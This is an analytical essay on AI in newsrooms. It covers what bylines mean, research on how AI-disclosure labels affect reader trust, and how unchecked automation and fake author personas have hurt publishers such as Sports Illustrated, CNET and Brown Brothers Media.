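A byline can mean that the named person gathered the facts, wrote the sentences, holds the opinions or accepts responsibility for the article. In most articles the same person does all four, so readers do not need to ask which one the byline refers to. When AI is used, the named person may do only some of them.

Cleveland.com, a news site in Ohio, gave a reporter the byline on a story that the reporter had not written. The site uses AI to turn reporters' material into drafts. This resembles an older practice in which reporters phoned in facts and a colleague on the rewrite desk wrote the story. If the reporter gathered the facts and checked the draft, the byline still identifies someone who can answer for it. But from the byline alone, readers may wrongly assume that the reporter chose the words. If a reporter had not seen the draft, the byline would assign responsibility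 to someone who had no chance to prevent an error.

The byline on an opinion piece means, above all, that the author holds the views. The Financial Times added a note to a column by the economist Ricardo Hausmann that had been condensed with AI. The newspaper's principles reserve the writing of its journalism for journalists and editors, and allow AI for "secondary article content" such as summaries and captions. A condensed column falls between the two, because AI changed the main text but did not supply the argument. The risk is that AI removes a qualification the author considers essential. Hausmann could check for that better than any editor, so knowing that he had approved the final version would help readers more than knowing that AI had shortened it.

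The Wall Street Journal defended a column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller when his use of AI came into question. There is a reasonable case for defending the opinions in such a column, because politicians and executives have long put their names to articles that aides drafted, and readers mainly want to know what these people think. But someone still has to check the statistics, because an AI tool can add a false one even if the author sincerely agrees with the conclusion.

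Crikey used a much stricter standard. Under its ban on AI, a byline guaranteed writing without any AI help, so it removed a contributor's articles even though she described only light editing. The Sydney Morning Herald also removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI while writing it, according to Tobitt. A complete ban is easy for readers to understand, but it treats a corrected comma like an invented quotation, which gives contributors a reason to hide minor uses. It is also unfair to enforce a ban on a writer who never received it, as Crikey did.

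Ars Technica revised its rules to deal specifically with attributed statements, which were the problem in its own case. The reporter's byline was accurate, but the story quoted an AI tool's words as Scott Shambaugh's.

These standards would lead to different results for the same article. Suppose a columnist writes 1,200 words, uses AI to cut them to 800 and checks the result before an editor checks the facts. The Financial Times would probably publish the article with a note, while Crikey's ban would exclude it. The EU's rule would not require a label because people reviewed the text. New York's bill probably wouldn't require one either, since AI did not generate most of the content.

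### A responsible person or a label

Pachal (2026), in *Every new AI launch is making the backlash worse*, argues that newsrooms need a disclosure policy less than they need a named person whom people can hold accountable. Readers can learn from a label how a publisher made an article, but not who will correct it. A label can even leave the checking to readers, if a publisher treats "AI may make mistakes" as an excuse not to do it. A named journalist could lose their reputation over an error, so they have a reason to open the source before approving a quotation.

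Naming a responsible person works only if that person has the time and authority to do the job. An editor named as responsible for 200 unread articles a day could apologise for errors but not prevent them. The EU's exception does not require a named individual. The guidelines allow a publisher to give the identity and contact details of a company or an editorial function instead, and to put them in a website's terms and conditions. That gives a complainant someone to write to, but creates less personal pressure than a byline.

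Responsibility is also hard to enforce when the use of AI is hidden. Editors could hold nobody to account for the articles bylined Margaux Blanchard and Daniel Robson. An editor can't demand extra checks on AI text without knowing that the writer used AI. Most of the newspapers that Russell and colleagues checked had no public AI policy, so readers couldn't hold them to one either.

The law has a similar gap. According to the European Commission, a publisher remains responsible for labelling when a freelancer uses AI on its behalf and under its control. But a company that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI does not have that duty. By analogy, a newspaper deceived by a freelancer might not have broken the labelling rule, even though it published the errors.

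Machine-readable marks may make undisclosed use of AI easier to find. AI providers that sign the code of practice put an invisible watermark in any text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The watermark is a pattern in word choice that software can detect. Orrick notes that providers may restrict detection tools for such text to verified experts, including journalists and fact-checkers, because the results are less reliable than for other media. An editor could use such a tool to screen a freelancer's article, but it would miss text from models without watermarks and perhaps thoroughly rewritten text.

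Readers can catch individual errors without being told that AI was used. The reader who questioned the New York Times's quotation from Pierre Poilievre did not need to know that AI had produced it, and the newspaper would have owed a correction whatever the cause. Knowing the cause is more useful for finding other errors. CNET could audit its AI-assisted explainers because it knew which ones they were. A newsroom without a record of which articles used AI would have to search its whole archive or hope that readers found the remaining errors.

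Editors who answer for a text need writers to tell them about any AI use, whether or not the publisher tells its readers. The Financial Times has promised to keep an internal register of newsroom experiments with AI. A similar record for each article, listing the tool, the task and the reviewer, would let an editor trace an error and check other work made in the same way. Readers would still have to trust that the record existed and that someone used it.

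## Trust, trustworthiness and the effect of an AI label

Trust is a reader's willingness to rely on an outlet, and trustworthiness is whether the outlet deserves it. Peter Vandermeersch's readers had good reason to trust a former editor-in-chief, but NRC could not find dozens of his quotations in the publications he cited. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures on trust, argues that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust. People should rely on those who are honest, competent and reliable, and not on those who aren't. To do that, they need evidence that helps them tell the two apart.

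Suppose two outlets use AI: a careful one that checks every draft against its sources and labels it, and a careless one that checks nothing and hides its AI use. Suppose also that half of all readers would rely on each outlet if neither used labels, and that a label lowers that share by five percentage points. In the table, a judgement is well placed when a reader relies on the careful outlet or declines to rely on the careless one.

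| Situation | Rely on the careful outlet | Rely on the careless outlet | Well-placed judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither outlet labels | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Only the careful outlet labels | 45% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Both outlets label | 45% | 45% | 50% |
| Readers can see which outlet checks | 60% | 30% | 65% |

When only the careful outlet labels its articles, readers' judgements get slightly worse. If a law forces both outlets to label, readers trust both less but are no better at telling them apart. In the last row, average trust is also 45%, but readers judge much better. A publisher or researcher who looked only at average trust would miss this difference.

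A reader who knows only that an article has an AI label may still be right to trust it less. In the audit of American newspapers, hallucinations were far more common in articles classified as AI-generated than in those classified as human-written. But almost none of the AI articles carried a disclosure, and newspapers that do disclose their use of AI may also be the ones that check the text. By contrast, a label required by the EU's rule is a sign of less checking, because the rule exempts reviewed text. Readers can't distinguish that label from one a careful outlet adds voluntarily.

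### How researchers measure trust

Most studies ask people how credible or accurate they find an article, or how much they trust the outlet that published it. A few measure what people do. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, offered British readers an outlet's weekly newsletter and then asked them to rate its accuracy, trustworthiness and overall quality from 1 to 5. Signing up takes some time and attention, so it is harder to do thoughtlessly than ticking a box. But sign-ups reflect more than trust. When participants explained their choice, 47% mentioned curiosity or novelty and only 1.8% trust or credibility.

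The measured effect of a label can also depend on how researchers test it. Asking people whether a label changed their trust invites them to give their opinion of AI. Someone who dislikes the technology may say they trust the story less, even if they read it as they would any other. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing the label to a randomly chosen group and comparing its ratings with those of a group that saw no label, because nobody then has to estimate their own reaction.

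General surveys of trust in news concern AI labels even less directly. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) puts overall trust in news at 37% across 48 markets, the lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015. Trust in the most widely used news brands has held up better. The institute links the decline to politicians' attacks on journalists, falling trust in institutions and the move to social media, so the figure is weak evidence of how AI labels affect trust.

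Ratings and sign-ups do not measure trustworthiness. In a typical experiment, every group reads the same text, so any difference between the groups comes from the label. This isolates the label's effect, but it cannot show whether labels help readers avoid bad articles. To test that, researchers have to include false articles.

### What people tell surveys

The latest figures on comfort with AI-made news come from *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026), for which the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries in August and September 2026. On average, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 19% with AI-made news under some human oversight, and 67% with news made by people. The 12% figure has not changed since 2024 (Coats, 2026, *Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds*), although weekly use of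 AI tools rose from 18% to 51% over the same two years in the six countries with earlier data.

Oversight raises comfort by only seven points. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) also covered news that a person leads with some help from AI, and 43% were comfortable with that. People therefore seem to care more about who does the main work than about whether somebody checks it afterwards. Comfort also varied by task. More respondents were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar (55%) or translating (53%) than with AI rewriting a story for different audiences (30%) or with artificial presenters or authors (19%). *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that discomfort in 2026 was especially high for commentary and opinion.

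Many people may give outlets little credit for oversight because they doubt it happens. In 2025 only 33% thought journalists always or often checked AI output before publishing it. The figure was 57% among people who strongly trusted the news and 19% among those who strongly distrusted it. A notice that a journalist has reviewed an article is therefore likely to reassure mainly readers who already trust the outlet.

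These answers describe attitudes, and behaviour does not always match them. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 9% of people in the six countries now use AI to get news, up from 3% in 2024. Across all nine countries, 72% of people who use AI for news trust the answers. These users are a minority and may not be the people who object to AI in newsrooms. But few of them can have read answers that an editor had checked, so discomfort in a survey does not mean that people will avoid AI-produced news.

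Most people also have little experience of AI labels. Only 24% said they had seen one on any content in the past week. The rest were mostly judging the idea of a label rather than one they had seen, which is one reason to look at experiments.

### The average effect of a label

Kim, Lee and Park combined 31 studies, with 41 measured effects, that compared news labelled as the work of AI with news labelled as the work of a person. People found both the message and its source less credible when the news was labelled as the work of AI, and the differences were small but statistically significant.

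Psychologists conventionally call an effect small if it is about a fifth of a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, a reader who sees the human label would give a higher rating than a reader who sees the AI label about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The two groups' ratings would mostly overlap, and an editor who talked to a dozen readers would be unlikely to notice a difference.

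*The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (2024), an earlier meta-analysis of 30 experiments, also found a small loss of credibility. It found no average effect on other evaluations of the news, but machine authorship did lower them when the news was about social and political topics rather than the environment. Kim and colleagues similarly tested whether the penalty was larger for topics that involve people's values. The estimated penalty was larger for these topics, but the difference was not statistically significant.

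The two analyses disagree about how the true author of a text changes the effect of an AI label. Experimenters can put an AI label on a reporter's story, or a reporter's name on a machine's. Kim and colleagues found that the AI label reduced credibility more when a person had written the article, while the earlier analysis found that it hurt evaluations more when a machine had. The two analyses measured different outcomes and probably covered different software. Older experiments often used template stories, whose stiff prose could confirm what readers expected from the label. On a good reporter's article, the label takes away credit that the writing would otherwise earn. This is speculation, but if Kim and colleagues are right, a blunt AI label most damages the credibility of articles that involved the least AI.

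Liçenji and Hoxha (2026) reviewed 47 studies and found no consistent penalty for AI. Most of the results they could extract showed no difference between news attributed to AI and news attributed to people.

A small effect would produce this pattern. If the true difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, an experiment with 100 people in each group has only about a 29% chance of finding a statistically significant result. Researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to raise that chance to 80%. Because a meta-analysis pools data from many studies, it can detect an effect that most of them missed individually. But its combined estimate will be too high if researchers publish significant results more readily than null ones. A small average penalty, close to zero in many situations, fits all three papers.

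Liçenji and Hoxha also distinguish between naming AI as the author and disclosing that a newsroom used it. Only 10 of their 47 studies tested disclosure, and most of those found no effect or one that depended on circumstances. A byline such as "written by an algorithm" is a much stronger statement than a note that AI shortened a reporter's story. Publishers should therefore be careful about applying the average penalty to their own notices, because much of the research behind it concerns articles credited to AI, which most of them don't publish.

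### What readers think the label means

Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested the label "AI-generated" on headlines. According to Adena and colleagues' summary, people penalised the labelled headlines even when they were accurate or when a person had written them. This may be because people assume full automation, as Altay and Gilardi say in the title of their paper.

If so, a label that suggests less automation should reduce trust less. Researchers at Florida State University (FSU) and Syracuse University compared three wordings and found that people considered messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced", according to FSU's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*. Liçenji and Hoxha likewise found that scepticism was more likely when a notice implied full automation and did not mention oversight or who was accountable.

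This gives publishers a reason to choose vague words. "AI-assisted" could describe a spelling check or a draft that a model wrote and an editor skimmed. If outlets use this milder term for both, readers will trust the drafted article more than they would if they knew how it was made, even though it is no more trustworthy.

Naming the task AI performed makes a label more informative, but the label still lowers trust. For *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026) ran a conjoint experiment with 683 people. Participants in this kind of experiment judge descriptions whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature. Every disclosure of a specific AI task lowered the perceived trustworthiness of the news, though some lowered it more than others.

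The method may exaggerate the reaction, because participants compare short descriptions in which AI use is one of only a few features. On a real news page, the headline, pictures and story also draw readers' attention. The variation between people may be the more useful result. Effects depended on political position and on knowledge of how journalists use AI, and Mattis and colleagues identified five groups of readers with different preferences. An average penalty can hide the difference between readers who don't mind at all and those who reject the article outright.

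### Labels on true and false posts

One experiment did include false material. In it, 433 people in China rated eight science posts in the style of the social network Weibo, four accurate and four misleading, all written by a language model. The posts covered subjects such as food safety and heart health, and each appeared at random with or without a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

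The label lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised that of the false ones. If it had encouraged people to check more carefully, only belief in the false posts should have fallen, and if it had made people suspicious in general, belief in both should have fallen. By O'Neill's standard, the result is worse than a general loss of trust, because the label made people less able to tell true from false.

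The researchers suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more credible, but also as poor at explaining, which makes accurate posts less credible. They add that attitudes to AI are more positive in China than in Western countries. A simpler possibility is that the notice made people less sure of their judgement, so they moved their ratings towards the middle of the scale. Because the researchers had used a pretest to select only accurate posts that scored above 3.5 and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, this shift would have lowered the credibility of true posts and raised that of false ones.

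Altay and Gilardi found no such reversal with headlines, where the label lowered belief whether or not the headline was true. The Chinese experiment covered only two subjects, removed the account names and used a notice that sounds more like a platform's accusation than a publisher's statement. These results don't justify concluding that labels on news make people believe falsehoods. Still, the label in neither experiment reduced belief in false claims more than in true ones, as a warning is supposed to do.

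### A trial in ten newsrooms

Trusting News, an American organisation that trains journalists to earn trust, worked with Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota and ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. The newsrooms put notices on real stories for which they had used AI. Most of the notices explained what AI had done and that a journalist had reviewed the result, and each linked to a survey. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports that 42% of respondents were less likely to trust the story after seeing the notice, while 30% were more likely to.

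These readers chose to answer, and people with strong feelings about AI were probably more willing to click. They were also unlike the general public. About 80% had at least a bachelor's degree, 92% were white and 43% were 55 or older. Thirty percent thought news organisations should never use AI. The 42% is therefore a poor estimate of how readers in general would react, though an outlet may care especially about the readers who respond.

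The same people liked the notices more than what they learned from them, so a reader can appreciate an outlet's honesty and still think less of the article. About 47% felt positive about the information in the notice and 32% felt negative. Many also wanted more detail than the newsrooms had given.

Trusting News and Toff also ran two randomised experiments with samples closer to the American public. In the first, 3,995 people read one of four stories from an invented news organisation. Notices that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents slightly lowered ratings of the organisation's trustworthiness. A notice that AI had written the first draft also lowered them, but not by a statistically significant amount. Readers probably don't mind transcription more than drafting, since with effects this small, chance can easily determine which result reaches significance.

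The second experiment had 2,008 participants and used real articles from Swiss Info and USA Today. A notice about AI summaries produced a small, statistically insignificant decrease in trust, and one about translation made practically no difference. The known brands and the links to each outlet's AI policy may have helped. Another explanation is that some people didn't see the notice. More than 80% noticed it at the bottom of the article or in a sidebar, but only 44% did when they had to move the cursor over an icon, and only 26% did for translation. A hidden notice leaves many readers uninformed, and it would probably not satisfy the EU's code of practice, which asks publishers to put the label where readers will see it at once.

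The first experiment also varied how much the notice explained. Confidence in the organisation rose as the notice included more detail about what AI had done, the human review and the newsroom's reasons for using AI. But confidence was highest when there was no notice or when the notice stated that no AI had been used, so the extra detail only partly offset the loss of confidence from mentioning AI.

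Readers who knew most about how journalists work reacted most strongly to the AI notice. They had the most confidence in the organisation without it and the least with it. The notice made no significant difference among people who knew little about journalism. Informed readers may understand better what can go wrong, in which case their reaction is partly well founded, or they may value the human work more and feel cheated. Either way, an outlet that discloses AI use risks losing the confidence of its best-informed readers, though the added detail helped most with this group.

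### What readers do when they suspect AI

Adena and colleagues tested how AI-generated pictures, rather than text, affect readers' behaviour. They showed 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Some saw the original news agency photograph, with or without its credit. Others saw an AI-generated version of the same scene, with or without a label. Participants knew beforehand that they could later ask for the outlet's newsletter.

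| Picture | Asked for the newsletter | Thought the picture was AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Real, no credit | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Real, with credit | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| AI, no label | 37.0% | 45.8% |
| AI, with label | 37.2% | 51.6% |

Neither the picture nor the label had a statistically significant effect on demand for the newsletter. The experiment was large enough to rule out average effects of more than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points, but it could have missed smaller ones.

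People's beliefs about the picture made a larger difference than the label. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to ask for the newsletter and rated the outlet lower, even when the picture was real. The label had little effect on average because it raised the share who thought the AI picture was AI-generated by only about six points. Even if that belief alone caused the full 10-point difference in newsletter requests, the label would have reduced requests by about 0.6 points overall, far too little for the experiment to detect.

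Adena and colleagues also report that AI pictures raised demand by about 10 points among people who failed to identify them. This comparison is misleading because people who misidentified the AI picture believed it was real, while people who misidentified the real photograph believed it was AI-generated. The 10 points therefore reflect the same gap between people who believed their picture was real and people who doubted it, rather than a benefit of undetected AI.

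It is less certain that the belief caused the drop in demand. Participants answered the question about the picture after deciding on the newsletter, and they could only answer yes or no. Those who already disliked the outlet might have been quicker to suspect that its picture was made with AI. To address this, the researchers used the random assignment of pictures and labels to estimate the effect of the belief itself. The estimated effect on perceived quality was negative and statistically significant. The estimated effect on newsletter demand was also negative, but too imprecise to be conclusive. So there is reasonable evidence that suspecting AI makes people think less of an outlet, and weaker evidence that it reduces demand for the outlet's newsletter.

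### The disclosure dilemma

Put together, the surveys and experiments seem to give publishers a reason to hide their AI use. The argument has three premises:

1. Readers want outlets to disclose AI use.
2. Disclosure lowers trust.
3. Silence costs less trust than disclosure.

The disclosure dilemma is that, if all three are true, a publisher that wants to keep its readers' trust should withhold information they have asked for.

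Many readers want journalists to disclose their use of AI, though the demand is easy to overstate. In earlier research by Trusting News, 94% of people wanted journalists to be open about AI, but agreeing to that takes no effort, and few people would tell a survey that they would rather not know. The strength of the demand also depends on the task. In the newsroom trial, 43% of respondents called disclosure "extremely important" for translation, and more than half did for every other use. These were the same self-selected readers as before, so the figures are probably high, but even much lower figures would mean that many readers want disclosure.

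AI labels also reduce trust, but the loss is small on average and depends on the wording, the task and the reader. Toff and Simon found in a separate experiment that disclosure lowered trust, but many studies and the newsletter test found no difference. The loss also depends on what readers assume when there is no label. If they assume that an unlabelled article is entirely a reporter's work, a labelled one looks worse by comparison. In 2025, 51% of people already believed that news media used AI always or often, but only about 15% said they often or always suspected that an outlet had used it without a label. If more people come to suspect unlabelled articles, outlets will lose less trust by disclosing their use of AI.

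Whether an outlet keeps more trust by not disclosing its use of AI depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose an outlet publishes 1,000 articles a year, 100 of them with AI help. If a label lowers trust by five points in each of those 100 articles, the total loss is 500 points. If exposure would lower trust by 10 points in all 1,000 articles for a year, the total loss would be 10,000. Disclosure is then the better choice if the chance of exposure is above 5% a year. If exposure would lower trust by only two points per article, the chance would have to be above 25%.

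The real chance of a public scandal appears to be low at present, since few of the newspapers that the audit found publishing undisclosed AI text have faced one. But the risk continues after publication because the articles stay online, and researchers can run a detector over many thousands of them, as they did in the audit. Detectors developed over the next few years could also expose AI use that a publisher hides today.

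It is harder to estimate how much trust an outlet loses when its hidden use of AI is exposed. Accounts of the known cases describe what happened to articles and careers but do not include surveys of readers before and after. Most cases also involved false quotations or invented authors, so even a measured fall in trust would not have shown how much was due to the hidden AI. Readers who learn that an outlet concealed something have a reason to doubt its honesty as well as its accuracy, which suggests that exposure reduces trust more than a label would.

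An outlet that says nothing about AI can also lose trust even if it uses none, because readers have learned that others use it secretly. In the British experiment, 47% of people thought a genuine, uncredited photograph was AI-generated, and those who did thought less of the outlet. The question offered only yes or no, so some of them were surely guessing, and asking it may have put the idea into their heads. The credit line reduced the mistaken belief by only about four points.

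So the third premise may hold for a single publisher in the short run but fail for publishers as a group. Each publisher that doesn't disclose its use of AI avoids a small penalty, but the suspicion this creates spreads to everyone, including reporters who wrote every word themselves. A careless outlet also gains more from silence than a careful one does, because it has no checks to describe and disclosure would bring it only the penalty. A careful outlet can describe checks that a careless one can't truthfully claim, but a bare AI label leaves them out.

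## How unchecked automation harms publishers

The argument that publishers harm themselves by automating without checks has five premises:

1. Unchecked automation produces more errors or more deception.
2. People find out.
3. They blame the outlet.
4. They then read it less, pay it less or trust it less.
5. The loss is larger than the savings.

If any one of these is false, a publisher can come out ahead even though its journalism has got worse.

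### More errors, but few discoveries

There is good evidence that automation without checks produces more errors. The audit of American newspapers found far more errors in AI-generated articles than in human-written ones, although it did not separate checked AI text from unchecked. Simple checks would have stopped many of the errors that became scandals. Waugh (2026), in *AI reporters churn out error-strewn stories for football websites*, describes three sports sites that used to employ several journalists. Their new owner, the marketing company Clickout Media, introduced AI-generated reporters, whose stories contained many errors and fabrications.

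The known cases, though, are only a tiny fraction of the faulty articles that the audit implies. Readers get little warning from the text itself. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (Song, Suau and Santos Silva, 2025) reports a June 2023 survey in which 1,601 people in Spain and Britain rated three false news stories from 1 (not true) to 8 (true). The ratings varied with the topic and the reader's age and politics, but did not differ significantly between stories written by ChatGPT and those written by a person. Models have become more fluent since then, so readers probably get no more warning from the text now.

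When nobody notices an error, the harm falls on readers and the people in the story. Suppose a newspaper saves $60,000 a year by not checking its AI text, and the errors cost readers and the people it covers $200,000 a year. A public scandal would cost the newspaper $1 million, but the chance of one is only 2% a year, so the newspaper's expected loss is $20,000 a year. On average, the newspaper gains $40,000 a year, while the newspaper, its readers and the people it covers together lose $160,000. The newspaper would have a financial reason to check its text only if the yearly chance of a scandal rose above 6%.

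### Who gets the blame

When a scandal breaks, the best-known brand involved tends to take the blame. Sports Illustrated's product reviews credited to invented writers came from an outside supplier, AdVon Commerce. The magazine became a notorious example of AI-generated journalism, while AdVon went on to form a cloud partnership with Google, according to Techdirt's *The Real Money In Modern 'Journalism'*.

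Outlets that readers reach through a search engine have less to lose when readers stop trusting them. Brown Brothers Media, a company that fills formerly respected news sites with AI-generated articles, claimed more than 50 million page views a month in 2025. On its *Company News* page, it also claimed over 200 million readers that year. If both figures are right, the average reader opened about three pages that year. Someone who visits that rarely may not remember the site's name and probably had little trust in it to begin with.

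### An experiment on trust, payment and advertising

Nanz, Binder and Matthes (2025), in *AI in the Newsroom*, tested how people respond to learning that AI writes an outlet's news. In October 2023 they gave 1,261 people in Germany, aged 18 to 60, short descriptions of two invented online outlets, one covering politics and the other entertainment, that were supposedly about to launch. Half read that trained journalists created everything at both outlets, and half read that generative AI did.

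Participants then used seven-point scales to rate whether each outlet would report fairly, correctly and without bias. They also rated how likely they were to pay for a subscription or single articles, and to use the outlet if it showed banner advertisements or a 15-second video advertisement every day.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Journalists | AI | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
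| Trust | 4.29 | 3.87 | 0.36 |
| Acceptance of advertising | 3.43 | 2.98 | 0.27 |
| Willingness to pay | 2.52 | 2.39 | 0.08 (not significant) |

Someone who read about journalists would give a higher trust rating than someone who read about AI around 60% of the time. The loss of trust was larger for the political outlet and among people who already believed that AI produces false information.

Willingness to pay may have stayed the same because most people did not expect to pay for either kind of outlet, which left little room for a drop. The result is also compatible with anything from a slight rise to a drop of about 0.3 points, so it does not prove that AI leaves subscriptions unaffected.

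The experiment probably overstates how readers would react to most real newsrooms, where AI does only part of the work and readers already have an opinion of the outlet. But some participants seem to have missed the key sentence. When asked whether trained journalists wrote the articles, the AI group gave an average answer of 3.45 out of 7, close to the middle of the scale. The effect could therefore be larger among people who took the information in. The experiment also did not involve a scandal, so it cannot show how readers react when they learn that an outlet has deceived them.

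### Sports Illustrated

The Arena Group was publishing Sports Illustrated under a licence when Futurism exposed the false authors in November 2023. Arena removed the articles and ended its work with AdVon, and two weeks later it dismissed its chief executive, Ross Levinsohn. In January 2024 the magazine announced that it would lay off most of its staff. The essay *How to Destroy a Literary Reputation in One Move* presents the layoffs as following the scandal by less than two months.

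The immediate cause of the layoffs was a missed $3.75 million payment to Authentic Brands Group, which owns the Sports Illustrated name and ended Arena's licence over the debt. Arena had been losing money before the false authors became public. The scandal might have made advertisers or lenders more cautious, but no published figures show this. Minute Media took over the magazine in March 2024.

The exposé clearly led to the deletions and the break with AdVon. It may have contributed to Levinsohn's dismissal, although Arena did not give it as the reason. There is no good evidence that it caused the layoffs.

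### CNET

CNET's errors in its AI-assisted finance explainers also damaged its standing with Wikipedia's volunteer editors. They maintain a list that rates the reliability of news outlets, which contributors use to decide what to cite. The technology blog Techdirt reports that Wikipedia stopped rating CNET "generally reliable" after the automated articles. Another reason was that the editors had come to doubt CNET's standards after the marketing company Red Ventures bought it in 2020.

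Red Ventures, which had paid $500 million for CNET, sold it to the publisher Ziff Davis in 2024, reportedly for a little over $100 million. Most of that fall in value must have had other causes, since the 77 explainers were a small part of CNET's output and many online publishers lost value over the same period. Nobody knows how much of the fall, if any, the scandal caused, but if it was even 1%, the scandal cost Red Ventures about $4 million, or $52,000 per explainer, far more than a writer would have charged.

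### Brown Brothers Media and Google

The clearest case of punishment is Brown Brothers Media, which had profited from automation for years. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported on 17 September that the company bought sites with established specialities and published many thousands of AI-generated articles a month on them. Former insiders said it had dismissed a large share of its writers in 2024. According to AV Club's *Read This*, a summary of the exposé, the network drew more page views than NPR.

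The company's sites also used more than 50 author personas, many with false credentials. It deleted dozens of the profiles after Futurism asked about them, and later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people", according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists*. Before the exposé, the company had publicly promised factual accuracy and "transparent authorship".

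Google at first gave Futurism only a generic comment. Madata.GR's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026) reported that about two weeks after the exposé, the sites had disappeared from Google News, and even a search for their exact names no longer found them. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported that the company had stopped publishing by 30 September, at least for the time being. Most of its traffic seemed to come from Google, so losing its place there would be reason enough to stop. GIJN reports that the company also continued to publish AI-generated stories under "editorial team" bylines or real people's names, but does not say whether this was before or after the halt.

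Google appears to have acted only after the exposé, so publicity was probably the trigger. It is less clear which of the company's practices Google objected to, because the sites had used AI text and false authors, plagiarised, and crowded Google News with slightly different versions of the same story.

Google's rules suggest that it cares more about deception than automation. *Google Adds Fake Author Warning To Helpful Content Guidance* (Southern, 2026) reports that in early October Google added a warning against fabricated author profiles to its advice for site owners. Its instructions for search raters had already described such profiles, according to the same article. The new wording also covers AI-generated portraits, *Google Updates Guidelines to Punish Sites That Use Fake Bylines* (Christian, 2026) reports. A site that published unchecked AI text under the byline "editorial team" might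 not break this particular rule.

Clickout Media's sites show how easily AI can be blamed for a penalty with several causes. The company buys news sites and uses their reputation to get links to online casinos into search results. *The SEO parasites buying, exploiting and ultimately killing online newsbrands* (Waugh, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Google appeared to remove two of them, VideoGamer and Esports Insider, and that many staff lost their jobs. VideoGamer had switched to AI-generated articles, according to the headline of Coleman's *Legacy Games Media Site VideoGamer Completely Removed From Google*. But Esports Insider's editors had continued to produce good journalism, according to The Esports Radar, which blames the owner's gambling strategy. AI text therefore cannot fully explain why both sites disappeared. Google told Press Gazette that it prohibits mass publishing mainly intended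 to manipulate search rankings, a rule that could apply whether people or AI write the articles.

### Whether the loss exceeds the savings

A publisher that does not plan to keep a site for long can use up the site's reputation for profit. Suppose a company buys a news site for $1 million, earns $100,000 a month from it after costs, and loses all its traffic when Google removes the site after 18 months. The company has still made $800,000. Waugh reports that Clickout typically abandons its sites once Google has penalised them. Clickout declared a £3 million loss on turnover of £40 million in the year to September 2024, which suggests that the strategy is not always so lucrative.

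An established newspaper has more to lose because it hopes to sell subscriptions under the same name for decades. But the people who built a site's reputation may not be the ones who decide how to use it. Maggie Ortlieb founded VegOut and ran it for about ten years before selling it. AV Club quotes her as regretting that the new owners had turned it into "just another AI-written content website".

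Legal claims can add to a publisher's losses. In April 2023 the German magazine Die Aktuelle advertised an interview with the racing driver Michael Schumacher, who has not appeared in public since a skiing accident in 2013. AI had generated his answers. The publisher dismissed the editor, and Schumacher's family obtained €200,000 in compensation. The magazine knew where the quotations came from, so checking the text against its source would not have prevented this.

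Microsoft's news portal, MSN, showed a photograph of the Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning beside an article about another broadcaster's trial over alleged sexual misconduct. An editor could have caught the mistake. The article came from BNN Breaking, a site that relied heavily on AI to rewrite other outlets' news. Fanning sued Microsoft and BNN. BNN closed in 2024, so a successful claim against it may be worth little.

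In general, a publisher is responsible for defamatory statements it publishes, whoever or whatever wrote them. In the United States, a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or had serious doubts about it, which is difficult if nobody read the text. A private person usually has to prove only negligence. Unchecked automation therefore creates more legal risk in stories about private people, although they are often the least able to afford a lawsuit.

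### Harm to other outlets

Careful outlets can lose readers to other publishers' automated articles. Harrison Dupré and Christian found that Brown Brothers' articles often appeared at the very top of Google News' personalised "For You" tab. A newspaper whose story appeared further down would have lost visits without knowing why.

Suspicion can also spread to outlets that do not use AI, as it did to the genuine photograph in the British newsletter experiment. The blog post *a right wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with ai* shows the risk of believing stories about AI's harms too readily. It passed on an article claiming that a company had bought 47 local papers and replaced much of their staff with AI, and that subscriptions then fell and printers refused the work. The blogger later added that some of the newspapers still seemed to exist and that the article's own journalists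 might not be real. The story may have been so easy to believe because it matched the five premises almost perfectly.

The false freelancers have made it slower to commission work from strangers. If a magazine considers 200 new contributors a year and holds a 15-minute video call with each, the calls take 50 hours. If one in 50 is an impostor, the magazine spends about 12 hours for each one it could catch. Editors who cannot spare the time may work only with writers they already know, which shuts out honest beginners.

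Reporters also have to spend longer ruling out false information. Elliott's *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026) describes how a ProPublica journalist came to think he had missed something major in a story he was finishing. He had found a real company's fictional website, and Google's AI-generated answers added to the confusion. The phone numbers listed online for this supposed multinational oil storage business also belonged to a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas and a gynaecologist's office.

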